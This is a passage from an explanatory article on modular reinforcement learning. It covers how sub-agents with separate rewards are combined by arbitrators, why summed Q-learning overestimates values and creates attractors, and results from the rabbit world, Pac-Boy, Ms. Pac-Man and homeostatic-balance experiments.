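# Whether sub-agents with their own goals can be combined into one coherent policy

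## What it means to build one policy from sub-agents with their own goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. Most such systems have one learner and one reward. Modular reinforcement learning instead divides the work among several learners, or sub-agents, that run side by side in one system. Each sub-agent has its own reward, but the system can take only one action at a time.

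In the usual arrangement, the sub-agents share a set of actions, and each observes its own part of the situation. At every step, each sub-agent sends a number for every available action to an arbitrator, which chooses one action. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) uses this design to split the job of following another car into two subtasks. Together the sub-agents make up the central agent, which people judge by the central reward. The difficulty is that each sub-agent learns to raise its own reward rather than the central one.

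A system can have separate parts without having separate goals. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller with four local modules (stabilise, avoid, approach, explore). Each module proposes a movement, and an arbitrator blends the proposals by weight. The whole system is trained on a single objective, so the modules divide the work but don't have conflicting goals. Combining parts into one policy is harder when each part learns from its own reward.

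### Where the idea comes from

Marvin Minsky argued in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent alone. In *Conflict*, a section of the book, a child at play has a Builder agent that stacks blocks and a Wrecker agent that knocks them down, and the two can conflict over whether the tower is high enough. Minsky's "principle of non-compromise", reproduced in the *Glossary of Terms* drawn from the book, holds that the longer such a conflict lasts, the weaker the agent above the conflicting pair becomes against its own competitors, until an agent such as Eat or Sleep takes over. Robotics researchers developed a similar picture. Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, built a controller in layers, the lowest for avoiding obstacles, the next for wandering and the next for exploring.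 All the layers run at once, and a higher one takes control by suppressing the output of those below, so no central chooser is necessary. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, let the choice emerge from modules that activate and inhibit one another. Researchers in animal behaviour called the same difficulty the action-selection problem. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, illustrated it with a zebra that could graze, head for water, or stand still to avoid being noticed by a predator. Tyrrell's mechanisms did not learn, and Humphrys (1997), in *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning*, argued that researchers had overlooked reinforcement learning as a way to solve the problem.

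### States, actions and values

A reinforcement-learning problem has a set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions. An action moves the agent to a new state, often partly by chance, and brings a reward, which may be zero or negative. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either outright or with set probabilities. The agent's task is to find the policy that brings the most reward in the long run.

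The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … is worth r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives 0.9 as the usual value. At that rate, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later is worth about 0.35 now.

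The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy doesn't need to plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Most learners have to estimate these values from experience. They start with arbitrary estimates, act (sometimes at random, to explore), and correct one estimate after each step.

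Suppose that the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The method called Q-learning then makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate that sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Sarsa, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, makes almost the same correction:

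Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, because it estimates how well things would go if the learner always made its own best choice from now on, whatever the agent actually does. Sarsa is on-policy, because it estimates how well things go under the agent's actual behaviour, including any actions the learner does not consider best. When a single learner controls the agent's actions, the gap between the two estimates narrows as random exploration decreases. The gap can remain for a sub-agent because it does not control which actions are taken.

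### The rabbit world

The small test world in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) is a good running example. A rabbit, a piece of food and a wolf share a 5-by-5 grid. The rabbit can move north, south, east or west. When it eats the food, new food appears elsewhere. When the rabbit meets the wolf, the wolf eats it and the rabbit reappears on another square, so the task never ends.

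One sub-agent learns to find food and another learns to avoid the wolf. The table shows their rewards for a single step, the sum of those rewards, and the central reward that Simpkins and Isbell chose.

| What happens in the step | Food sub-agent | Wolf sub-agent | Sum of the two | Central reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbit eats | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
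| The rabbit meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

The main reason to split the task is that it leaves far fewer states to learn. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so a single learner that tracks all three faces 25³ = 15,625 states. The food sub-agent needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, which makes 25² = 625 states, and the wolf sub-agent likewise needs 625. With four moves per state, the single learner needs a table of 62,500 Q-values, while the two sub-agents need 5,000 between them. The difference grows as the task does. If a mate is added to the grid, the single learner has 390,625 states, while the modular design gains one more sub-agent with 625.

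Modularity may have advantages besides size. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) trained agents to keep several internal variables in balance, as a body does with its temperature and water. They compared a single deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) with a modular agent that had a separate Q-learner for each variable. The modular agent learned from less experience, hardly needed its designers to impose random exploration, and coped better with disturbances unlike those in its training.

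The drawback is that each sub-agent's states leave out part of the world. The food sub-agent in the rabbit world has no wolf in its states, so it will recommend a path through the wolf's square if that is the shortest way to a meal. Sprague and Ballard (2003), whose test world Simpkins and Isbell adapted, say in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* that policies that sub-agents optimise separately may or may not perform well after they are merged.

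The choice between Q-learning and Sarsa also matters here. Suppose the rabbit has just stepped towards the food, and the food sub-agent has received its usual reward of −0.1. From the new square, the food sub-agent's best move has a Q-value of 0.8, but the wolf is close, so the central agent retreats, a move the food sub-agent values at only 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning corrects the previous estimate towards −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62, while Sarsa corrects it towards −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. The higher figure would be right if the food sub-agent alone controlled the rabbit, but the central agent chooses the moves.

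### How the sub-agents' rewards relate to the central reward

Writers on modular systems often treat three different situations as one, which causes much of the apparent disagreement in the field.

Sub-agents are easiest to combine when their rewards add up to the central reward. A conflict between two of them is then only a trade-off within that total. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that such sub-agents can produce the best possible overall policy if each learns with Sarsa and the arbitrator adds their Q-values. If they use Q-learning instead, the resulting policy is worse than the best possible one.

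The rabbit world, as given in the table, is effectively an example of this. Each sum in the table equals 2.2 times the central reward, minus 1.1. In a task that never ends, multiplying all rewards by a positive number and subtracting a constant at every step does not change the ranking of policies. A rabbit that maximised the sum of its sub-agents' rewards would therefore also maximise the central reward.

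The match is fragile. In one experiment, Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf sub-agent's rewards by ten, which changes the sums to 2.0 for eating, 0.9 for an uneventful step and −10.1 for meeting the wolf. Before the change, the loss from meeting the wolf, measured against an uneventful step, equalled the gain from eating, as it does in the central reward. Now the loss is ten times the gain. The wolf sub-agent's own favourite move in every state stays the same, because only its reward scale, the size of the units used for its reward, has changed.

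Each sub-agent's reward can be sensible on its own and still be only loosely related to the central reward. Simpkins and Isbell allow for no relation at all, because they want programmers to be able to reuse an existing wolf-avoiding module in a new agent. Whoever wrote the module cannot have known what units the other modules would use for reward.

In both of these situations, a sub-agent reports whatever Q-values it has learned. A strategic sub-agent also learns or chooses what to report in order to raise its own reward. For example, a strategic food sub-agent could gain by overstating the value of the next meal, since a larger number has more influence on the arbitrator. Humphrys is referring to selfish competition when he describes a decentralised mind full of internal tension. AIhub's *decentralized reinforcement learning global decision making via local economic transactions* (2020)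 likens the standard method, in which one objective governs every adjustable part, to a command economy, and contrasts it with a society of simpler agents.

A result about one of these situations does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a proof that summing works when the rewards share a total does not cover a system that combines modules from three different authors, and concerns about exaggerated reports do not apply to sub-agents whose reports are fixed by their learning rule.

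### What "coherent" means here

People use the word "coherent" loosely. The essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* roughly defines an agent as coherent if it switches to a better strategy for its goals once it knows of one. Another, *Why Subagents?*, cites coherence theorems, mathematical results which generally hold that a system either acts as if it maximised a single measure of value or wastes resources. Both ideas are useful, but neither mentions the central reward. An assembly of sub-agents can also go wrong in more than one way, so three separate tests are clearer.

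One test is whether the central agent is consistent over time, meaning that it does not undo its own plans. A rabbit fails this test if it steps east towards the food, then west, then east again while the wolf stays where it is. The food sub-agent loses 0.1 on every such step, and the wolf sub-agent gains nothing that it would not have had anyway. A fixed policy can produce this behaviour if its action is "go east" on one square and "go west" on the next. Turning back because the wolf has moved is not a failure, since the state has changed.

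Another test is that if every sub-agent prefers one option to another, the central agent should not take the worse one. In the rabbit world, if the wolf is to the west and the food is to the east, both sub-agents may rank "east" first, and going north would then be hard to justify. Simpkins and Isbell list a condition of this kind, unanimity, among five that an ideal arbitrator would meet. But Bhat, Isbell and Mateas had already shown that no arbitrator can meet all five when there are three or more actions.

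Requiring a policy to respect sub-agents' agreement about single actions is weaker than requiring it to respect their agreement about whole policies. For example, two sub-agents might each rank a different move first and both rank waiting second. An arbitrator that always waits never overrides a preference they share, but both sub-agents get nothing, and both would do better if it alternated between their preferred moves. The stricter requirement is that the policy be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one sub-agent without being worse for another.

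The remaining test, the score on the central reward, can be used only if someone has defined that reward. Simpkins and Isbell defined one for the rabbit, and Tyrrell takes expected genetic fitness as the measure for an animal. Minsky's child has no such measure, so only the tests of consistency and agreement apply.

A policy can pass the other two tests and still do badly on this one. If the wolf sub-agent alone decides every move, the rabbit follows one consistent aim. It also never takes an action that both sub-agents rank below some other, because it always takes the one the wolf sub-agent ranks highest. But it eats only when it finds food by chance, so it earns little more than 0.5 per step. A rabbit that avoided the wolf just as well and ate on every fifth step would average 0.6.

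## Adding up the sub-agents' values

The most direct way to combine sub-agents is for the arbitrator to add up the Q-values they report for each action. The central agent then takes the action with the largest total. Russell and Zimdars called this design Q-decomposition. Sprague and Ballard published essentially the same method in the same year, in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, under the name GM-Sarsa(0). On this view, a coherent policy requires no negotiation or complex arbitrator, as long as the sub-agents report the right Q-values.

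Russell and Zimdars preferred that sub-agents report a value for each move rather than only recommend one, because the arbitrator can then find a compromise. Suppose the food sub-agent values going east at 0.8, south at 0.7 and west at 0.4, while the wolf sub-agent values east at 0.1, south at 0.8 and west at 0.9. If each only named its favourite, the arbitrator would have to choose between east and west. Adding the values gives 0.9 for east, 1.3 for west and 1.5 for south, so the arbitrator picks south, which both sub-agents rate highly although neither ranks it first.

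### Why the sum can be exactly right

Suppose that the sub-agents' rewards add up to the central reward at every step, and that all of them use the same discount factor. Write f for the food sub-agent's reward, w for the wolf sub-agent's, and r = f + w for the total. Now fix any policy π for the whole rabbit, good or bad. The rabbit's Q-value under that policy is an average, written E, over everything that might happen:

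Q(s, a) = E[(f₁ + w₁) + γ(f₂ + w₂) + γ²(f₃ + w₃) + …]

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the terms separate:

Q(s, a) = E[f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …] + E[w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …]

The first part is the food sub-agent's Q-value and the second is the wolf sub-agent's, both for the same policy π. The values add up only if every sub-agent evaluates the same future behaviour.

Sarsa meets the condition because it learns from the action a′ that the rabbit really takes next. The two sub-agents make these corrections after each step:

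Q_food(s, a) ← Q_food(s, a) + α × (f + γ × Q_food(s′, a′) − Q_food(s, a))

Q_wolf(s, a) ← Q_wolf(s, a) + α × (w + γ × Q_wolf(s′, a′) − Q_wolf(s, a))

Adding the two lines gives

Q_sum(s, a) ← Q_sum(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q_sum(s′, a′) − Q_sum(s, a))

which is the Sarsa correction for a single learner with reward r. If both sub-agents see the full state and share a learning rate, the assembly is a single Sarsa learner that keeps its accounts in two columns. Under the standard conditions (the learner keeps trying every action in every state while its random moves and its learning rate shrink at suitable speeds), single-learner Sarsa ends at the best policy, and so the assembly does too. This is the global optimum that Russell and Zimdars proved.

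The equivalence also means that sub-agents that all see everything learn no faster together than a single learner would. The modular design's tables are smaller because each sub-agent ignores part of the world, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Russell and Zimdars say that smaller state spaces suffice in some cases. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, object that a sub-agent with a partial view generally cannot estimate the value of the joint behaviour accurately, and that Sprague and Ballard did not address this problem. For example, the food sub-agent can't see the wolf, so the rabbit's retreats appear random to it.

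Separate columns are useful even when they save nothing, because an engineer can read them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use them to explain an agent's choices as trade-offs between types of reward. In the example above, the rabbit goes south instead of east because it gains 0.7 in safety and gives up 0.1 in food value. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extend the idea to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program learns the policy and another learns to evaluate it. They use the separate values to help designers work out why training failed.

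### When each sub-agent assumes it will take control

Q-learning does not meet the condition, because it calculates each sub-agent's values as if that sub-agent would choose every later action. The food sub-agent's values are calculated for a future of uninterrupted eating, and the wolf sub-agent's for a future of uninterrupted fleeing. The arbitrator then adds these values together, even though the two futures cannot both happen.

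Summed Q-learning overestimates values because it maximizes each sub-agent's value before adding them, when it should add first. The correct value for the whole agent uses the next action with the highest total, max over a′ of [Q_food(s′, a′) + Q_wolf(s′, a′)]. Summed Q-learning instead uses max Q_food(s′, a′) + max Q_wolf(s′, a′), where each maximum can fall on a different action. The second quantity is larger unless some action is best for both sub-agents, so the summed values are too high wherever the sub-agents disagree about what to do next.

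Overestimating every action by the same amount would do no harm, since the arbitrator only compares actions. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) gives a two-step example in which the error differs between actions. An animal chooses left or right and then chooses again, and the outcomes bring different amounts of two equally valued juices. With the best second choice, left is worth 3.5 in total and right is worth 4.5. Summed Q-learning gives both a value of 5, inflating left by 1.5 and right by 0.5. An agent that chooses in proportion to these values therefore picks the worse side half the time. Mahajan and Seymour attribute the faulty method to Russell and Zimdars, but Russell and Zimdars described it as the version that fails.

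The error can also stop an agent from acting at all. Laroche and colleagues describe a state with three actions: achieve the first sub-agent's goal, achieve the second's, or stay put. Achieving either goal ends the task. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, achieving either one scores 1, because one sub-agent gets its reward and the other gets nothing. Waiting scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each sub-agent assumes that its own goal will be achieved one step later. The agent therefore waits, and since it faces the same choice at every step, it waits forever.

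Waiting one step and then acting is actually worth 0.9. The agent could get the other 0.9 only by achieving both goals, which the task does not allow.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Leaving out the weights that an arbitrator may attach to its sub-agents, they define it as a state x where

max over a of Σ Q_j(x, a) < γ × Σ max over a of Q_j(x, a)

Here Q_j is the value sub-agent j learns through Q-learning, and Σ adds over all the sub-agents. The left side is the highest total value any action can get now. The right side is the total value the sub-agents would claim after losing a turn. The paper proves that a state is an attractor exactly when an agent choosing by these sums would stay there if it could. If no action keeps the agent in place, it may still move among several such states without ever finishing anything.

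The case resembles Buridan's ass, which dies between food and water because it cannot choose between equally good options. A coin toss would save the ass, but the agent has no tie to break, because waiting scores 1.8 and acting scores 1. Waiting can also win when the goals are unequal. With goals worth 8 and 1, waiting scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is still more than the larger goal is worth. With goals worth 10 and 1, waiting scores 9.9, which is less than 10, so the agent acts.

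Ordinary navigation produces attractors too. In another example from the same paper, an agent stands with a wall to its south and three fruits around it. The published values are consistent with the fruits being two steps away to the north, east and west. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so it scores γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall leaves the agent in place and delays each sub-agent by one step, so it scores 3γ². At a discount factor of 0.9, the wall scores 2.43 and a step towards a fruit scores about 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

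The wall has the highest total value for every discount factor between 0.5 and 1, so one possible remedy is to lower the discount factor. This increases the relative loss from a wasted turn and gives future rewards less weight. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur in a deterministic task if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four moves the limit is one third, which makes the agent very short-sighted. A fruit ten steps away is then worth about 0.00005 times as much as a fruit one step away.

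Attractors cannot form at any discount factor if no action is ever worse for a sub-agent than losing a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition when each sub-agent looks after one job and work on one job never sets back another. Navigation does not meet it, since a step towards one place is often a step away from another. Without attractors, an agent keeps making progress, but it may still do things in a poor order.

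### Three assumptions about who acts next

Laroche and colleagues trace the trouble to what each sub-agent assumes about later actions, and they compare three assumptions by analogy with a human adviser. An egocentric adviser answers as if they were going to make all the later decisions. An agnostic one treats every later decision as equally likely, and an empathic one predicts what the person asking will really do. For a sub-agent with reward r_j, the assumption settles which value of the next state goes into the estimate:

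- egocentric: r_j + γ × (the largest Q_j(s′, a′) over all a′)
- agnostic: r_j + γ × (the average of Q_j(s′, a′) over all a′)
- empathic: r_j + γ × Q_j(s′, a*), where a* is the action the arbitrator would choose in s′

The two-goal example separates them. The table uses goals worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Assumption | Summed value of waiting | Summed value of taking a goal | What the agent does |
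|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.80 | 1 | Waits forever |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | 1 | Takes a goal |
| Empathic | 0.90 | 1 | Takes a goal |

The agnostic assumption avoids attractors because all the sub-agents evaluate the same random policy, so their values add up correctly to the value of behaving at random. An agent that picks the best action by those values is guaranteed only to do better than a random one. It does especially badly near danger. In a corridor beside a stationary ghost, a random walker with four moves has one chance in four of stepping into the ghost at each turn. The risk of that accident lowers the agnostic values even though the arbitrator would never make the move. Laroche and colleagues remark that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge.

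Under the empathic assumption, the sub-agents evaluate the arbitrator's own policy, much as Sarsa does but without the exploratory moves. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every sub-agent sees the full state, the system reaches the best overall policy. The sub-agents' estimates add up to r + γ × Q_sum(s′, a*). Since a* is by definition the action with the largest sum, this equals r + γ × max Q_sum(s′, a′), with the maximum taken after summing. That is the equation for the optimal values of the whole task, and it has only one solution.

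Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, built this correction into a broader family of algorithms and proved that all of them converge. Each reward channel may also store its values on its own transformed scale, such as a logarithmic one, which helps when rewards in one game range from 10 to 5,000 points. Every channel learns from the action that is best for the total. They warn that a single channel's value is then meaningful only when combined with the others. That seems too strong when the scales aren't transformed, because a channel's value then converges to what that channel earns under the joint policy, rather than the most it could earn alone.

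The requirement of full state information is more restrictive. Without the wolf's position, the food sub-agent can't compute the arbitrator's next move, so it has to use its own guess in place of a*. With guesses in the equation, the maximum of the sum no longer reappears, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. The proof therefore applies only when every sub-agent has the full state, but designers mostly want to reduce the number of states each sub-agent must handle.

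*Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) partly fills this gap. For a system of two parts under any fixed joint policy, it bounds the error from replacing the system's Q-value with the sum of two values learned from local observations. The bound depends on how strongly the two parts' movements are linked and how far the joint reward is from a sum of local rewards. When both are small, the error is small. The rabbit's case doesn't fit this condition well, because a sensible joint policy makes the rabbit's next square depend on the wolf, which the food sub-agent can't see.

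On-policy learning has its own problem when priorities change. A Sarsa sub-agent learns how well its goal is met under the agent's current behaviour, which reflects whichever goal matters most at the time. Mahajan and Seymour simulated an agent whose priority switched back and forth between two juices. While it pursued the second juice, its Sarsa values for the first drifted, because they now measured how much of the first juice the agent got while pursuing the second. When the priority switched back, the agent had to relearn them. Q-learning avoids this problem because each sub-agent keeps learning about its own best behaviour, whatever the agent is doing.

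Mahajan and Seymour propose a compromise that they call soft Q-learning. It penalises the agent for departing from a default policy, and it replaces the maximum over next actions with

V(s) = τ × log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)]

where E averages over the actions of the default policy and τ is a positive number. With a uniform default policy, this formula slides between two of the assumptions above. As τ approaches 0 it becomes the maximum, which is the egocentric value, and as τ grows it approaches the plain average, which is the agnostic one. The separately learned values then combine exactly, provided that the same kind of soft maximum combines them and defines the composite reward. This proviso limits the result, because a soft maximum of two rewards is not their sum. Mahajan and Seymour report that a version with added rewards also does better than summed Q-learning.

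They tested the method in a world of four rooms with three possible goals, and changed which goal had priority every 1,000 episodes. Soft Q-learning collected the most reward of the methods they compared. But only one goal mattered at a time, so the test measured how quickly an agent can switch goals, not how well it can compromise between them.

### Pac-Boy: the three assumptions in practice

Laroche and colleagues found that egocentric values are the most common choice in the literature, even though they are wrong. One reason is that they are easy to learn. In a small experiment, the researchers trained neural networks to evaluate positions on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits, using only 1,000 example positions per network. The networks learned either the true discounted value, which depends on the best order for collecting the fruits, or the egocentric sum, which depends only on the distance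 to each fruit. An agent with perfect knowledge does much better with the true values, but with limited data the networks learned the egocentric sum more easily, and faster still when they learned a separate value for each fruit. Performance with the egocentric sum collapsed as the discount factor approached 1, because of attractors.

Their larger test used Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Boy moves through a maze with 76 positions. At the start, each of the other 75 positions has an even chance of holding a fruit. Two ghosts move at random. Pac-Boy gains 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. A game ends when no fruit is left or after 300 steps. The game has about 10²⁸ states, too many for a table, but each possible fruit position has its own sub-agent that tracks only Pac-Boy's position and whether that fruit is still there.

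With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric system behaved as the theory predicts. Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close, dodged it, and went back to waiting. The system scored barely better than a simple linear learner with no sub-agents. When Laroche and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.4, the same design played almost perfectly. The theorem did not guarantee this success, because 0.4 is above its limit of one third and the game has negative rewards. The design worked because heading for the nearest fruit happens to be close to the best strategy in this maze.

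The empathic system, with a discount factor of 0.9, was nearly as good and learned a near-optimal policy after 10 epochs of training. Because its sub-agents observed only part of the state, it was not guaranteed to converge, but Laroche and colleagues never saw it fail to. It had some trouble with the last few fruits. The agnostic system had more trouble with them and rarely cleared the maze, because the penalties for distant ghosts outweighed the rewards for the few fruits left.

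When Laroche and colleagues added random errors to the rewards, the ranking changed, and the empathic system did better than the short-sighted egocentric one even when the empathic system's errors had 100 times the variance. At a discount factor of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away contributes about 0.0003 to a Q-value, so even slight noise hides it. At 0.9, the same fruit contributes about 0.39. A low discount factor therefore solves the problem of attractors only where nearby rewards are a good guide and the sub-agents measure them with little noise.

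### Ms. Pac-Man: the strongest practical case

The same research group produced the most impressive result for adding values. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Ms. Pac-Man, then one of the harder games in the standard collection of Atari tests. The player moves through a maze eating pellets, worth 10 points each, while being chased by four ghosts. Special pellets briefly turn the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat the ghosts for extra points. A player who touches an ordinary ghost loses a life.

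Their system gives every pellet, fruit and ghost its own sub-agent. Learning so many values separately would be slow, so the sub-agents share simpler estimates. For each pair of positions in a maze, the system learns a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how soon a randomly moving player would get from one to the other. To value a pellet, it looks up the estimate for reaching the pellet's position and multiplies it by the pellet's points. It values a ghost the same way, but with a multiplier of −1,000, and looks up a different position as the ghost moves. The arbitrator adds up the sub-agents' values for each of the nine joystick actions and chooses the action with the highest total.

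This is the agnostic assumption. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised by how well it worked in navigation, but they had already seen it succeed on a simpler task, collecting fruit on a 10-by-10 grid. There, sub-agents that evaluated random behaviour led to better play than sub-agents that used Q-learning with the same network. An ordinary deep Q-network of the same shape did clearly worse.

Dividing the problem makes it far smaller. Van Seijen and colleagues put the number of possible inputs at about 10⁷⁷. The system solved the game with close to 1,800 position estimates, each covering only about 1,000 states, so a plain lookup table could hold each one. The accompanying table shows the final scores for games that begin either from the usual opening or from random points along a human player's game.

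| Player | Usual opening | Random starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human baseline | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning system | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with the same object maps | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C was a standard deep-learning method of the time. In the last row, it received the same object locations as the modular system but barely improved on its score from raw pixels, which suggests that the locations alone don't explain the modular system's win. A3C also trained for 800 million frames, against about 150 million for the modular system. The modular system still had an advantage, because its design also specified which reward belonged to which object and that each object mattered only through its position. But in the fruit task, van Seijen and colleagues found that a single learner could not exploit this kind of knowledge. When they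 gave the ordinary Q-network a structure that hid irrelevant inputs from each part, it performed worse, while the modular system improved.

These scores required more than the plain sum. The first version kept repeating the same bad route, so van Seijen and colleagues added a component that outputs random values for the first 50 steps of each game. The system's score then climbed to about 10,000 points and began to decline. Recordings showed that it could not finish levels. On a full board, the values of many pellets balance the ghosts' −1,000 multipliers, but the last three pellets can contribute at most 30 in total, and the ghosts' penalties outweigh them even when the ghosts are far away. More training made this worse, because the system learned to associate the penalty with more and more situations.

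van Seijen and colleagues repaired this by hand. They rescaled the combined value of everything that earns points so that it always runs from 0 to 1, and they reduced the ghost multiplier to −10. After this change the last pellet on the board has as much influence as a whole boardful had at the start. The exchange rate between points and safety therefore shifts as the board empties, and the arbitrator no longer adds up the parts of any fixed reward. Even before the repair, the penalty for ghosts was the designers' invention, since the game itself deducts no points for losing a life.

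The system's success is good evidence that dividing a reward makes a hard problem learnable. But it only weakly supports the theorem about Sarsa, because the sub-agents evaluated random behaviour instead of the joint policy, and people chose the weights by watching the system play. Setting such weights when the sub-agents' reward scales have nothing in common is a separate problem, and the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on adding up preferences is relevant to it.

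When values are summed, a component with large enough values can determine which action is chosen. Van Seijen and colleagues added a component that records any sequence of actions that completes a level without losing a life. When the same level recurs, it assigns each recorded action such a high value that the arbitrator has to choose it. With this component the system reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. The component relies on the game always starting the same way, and they say that it does not generalise.

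### Keeping several needs in balance

Dulberg and colleagues tested summing the sub-agents' values on a task where the goals compete throughout the agent's life. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different location. It has an internal level for each resource, which starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 per step and rises with the amount of the matching resource at the agent's location, so if the agent stays where one resource is plentiful, the other three levels fall. The agent sees only the 3-by-3 patch around it and must learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

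The modular agent added the values from its four Q-networks. The single agent had one larger network, and each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents a discount factor of 0.5, which worked best for the single agent.

Dulberg and colleagues first varied how long each agent explored at random before relying on what it had learned, from 1 step to 10,000. The single agent improved as the period grew, while the modular agent hardly changed and, with just one step, did as well as or better than the best single agents. They suggest that disagreement between modules produces exploration. When thirst controls the agent's movements, the food module ends up in places it would not have chosen and learns from them. This benefit depends on off-policy learning, which lets a module learn about its own best behaviour from another module's choices. Off-policy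 learning, though faulty in theory, therefore has a real advantage over Sarsa here, and the low discount factor probably kept attractors from undermining it.

In a second experiment, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life, well outside the range it had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels near 5. The single agent failed to keep them stable and showed no clear recovery.

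The reward formulas may account for part of that difference. Each module's reward is the reduction in the square of its own level's distance from 5. The single agent's reward is the reduction in the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four distances. When only one level is off, by 1, correcting it earns a reward of 1 under either formula. Once another level is stuck at 20, a distance of 15, the sum contains a constant 15⁴ = 50,625, and the same correction earns the single agent only about 0.002, while the module still earns 1. If Dulberg and colleagues applied the formula as printed, the disturbance left the single agent with almost no incentive to correct its other levels. A fairer test would give the single agent the plain sum of the modules' rewards. This problem probably affects the exploration result less, since no level there was stuck so far from its target.

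A later article from the group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to more environments. Modular agents again explored without being told to, adapted better when the environment changed, and kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. The article attributes this partly to exploration and partly to the modules representing the information relevant to each need more efficiently.

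In these experiments, balance was itself the central reward. But when balance is only a means to something else, sub-agents can look after needs well and still leave the central agent's task undone. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents that had a task to solve and also received bounded rewards for relieving their needs. The agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, even though solving it was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked.

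Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a more complex arbitrator might do better than a plain sum. It could, for example, be another learner that changes the weight of each need as conditions change. In Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q, the arbitrator has its own reward.

### When the rewards do not add up

The proofs that adding leads to the best policy, for Sarsa and for the empathic assumption, require the central reward to be a sum and every step from the rewards to the decision to preserve sums. Taking a maximum inside each sub-agent does not preserve sums, and neither does a step in GRPO, a widely used method for training language models. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) studies GRPO in models that handle both images and text, which developers often train on a composite reward, with one part for a correct answer and another for the right format. GRPO samples a group of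 answers and measures each one's reward against the spread of rewards in the group. The spreads of the parts do not add up to the spread of the total, so optimising each part separately gives a somewhat different result from optimising the total. The paper proves that the loss from separate optimisation is small when the parts vary almost independently, when the group is large, or when there are few parts. Format and accuracy usually vary almost independently, because a well-formatted answer can still be wrong.

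A mismatch with the central reward sometimes does little harm. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) trained robots on a reward designed to align each robot's interests with the swarm's. It then replaced that with a self-interested reward, which penalizes time spent handling collisions and counts other time as productive. The modular learner maintained its performance, while the non-modular one deteriorated sharply. The researchers say they have no explanation yet, so it would be rash to rely on this result elsewhere.

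Adding can also fail because the value of one part's action depends on what another part does. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) examines this with two machine components, each with its own agent that can repair it or do nothing. Each agent assigns values only to its own actions, and the method fits these values so that their sum is as close as possible to the joint reward.

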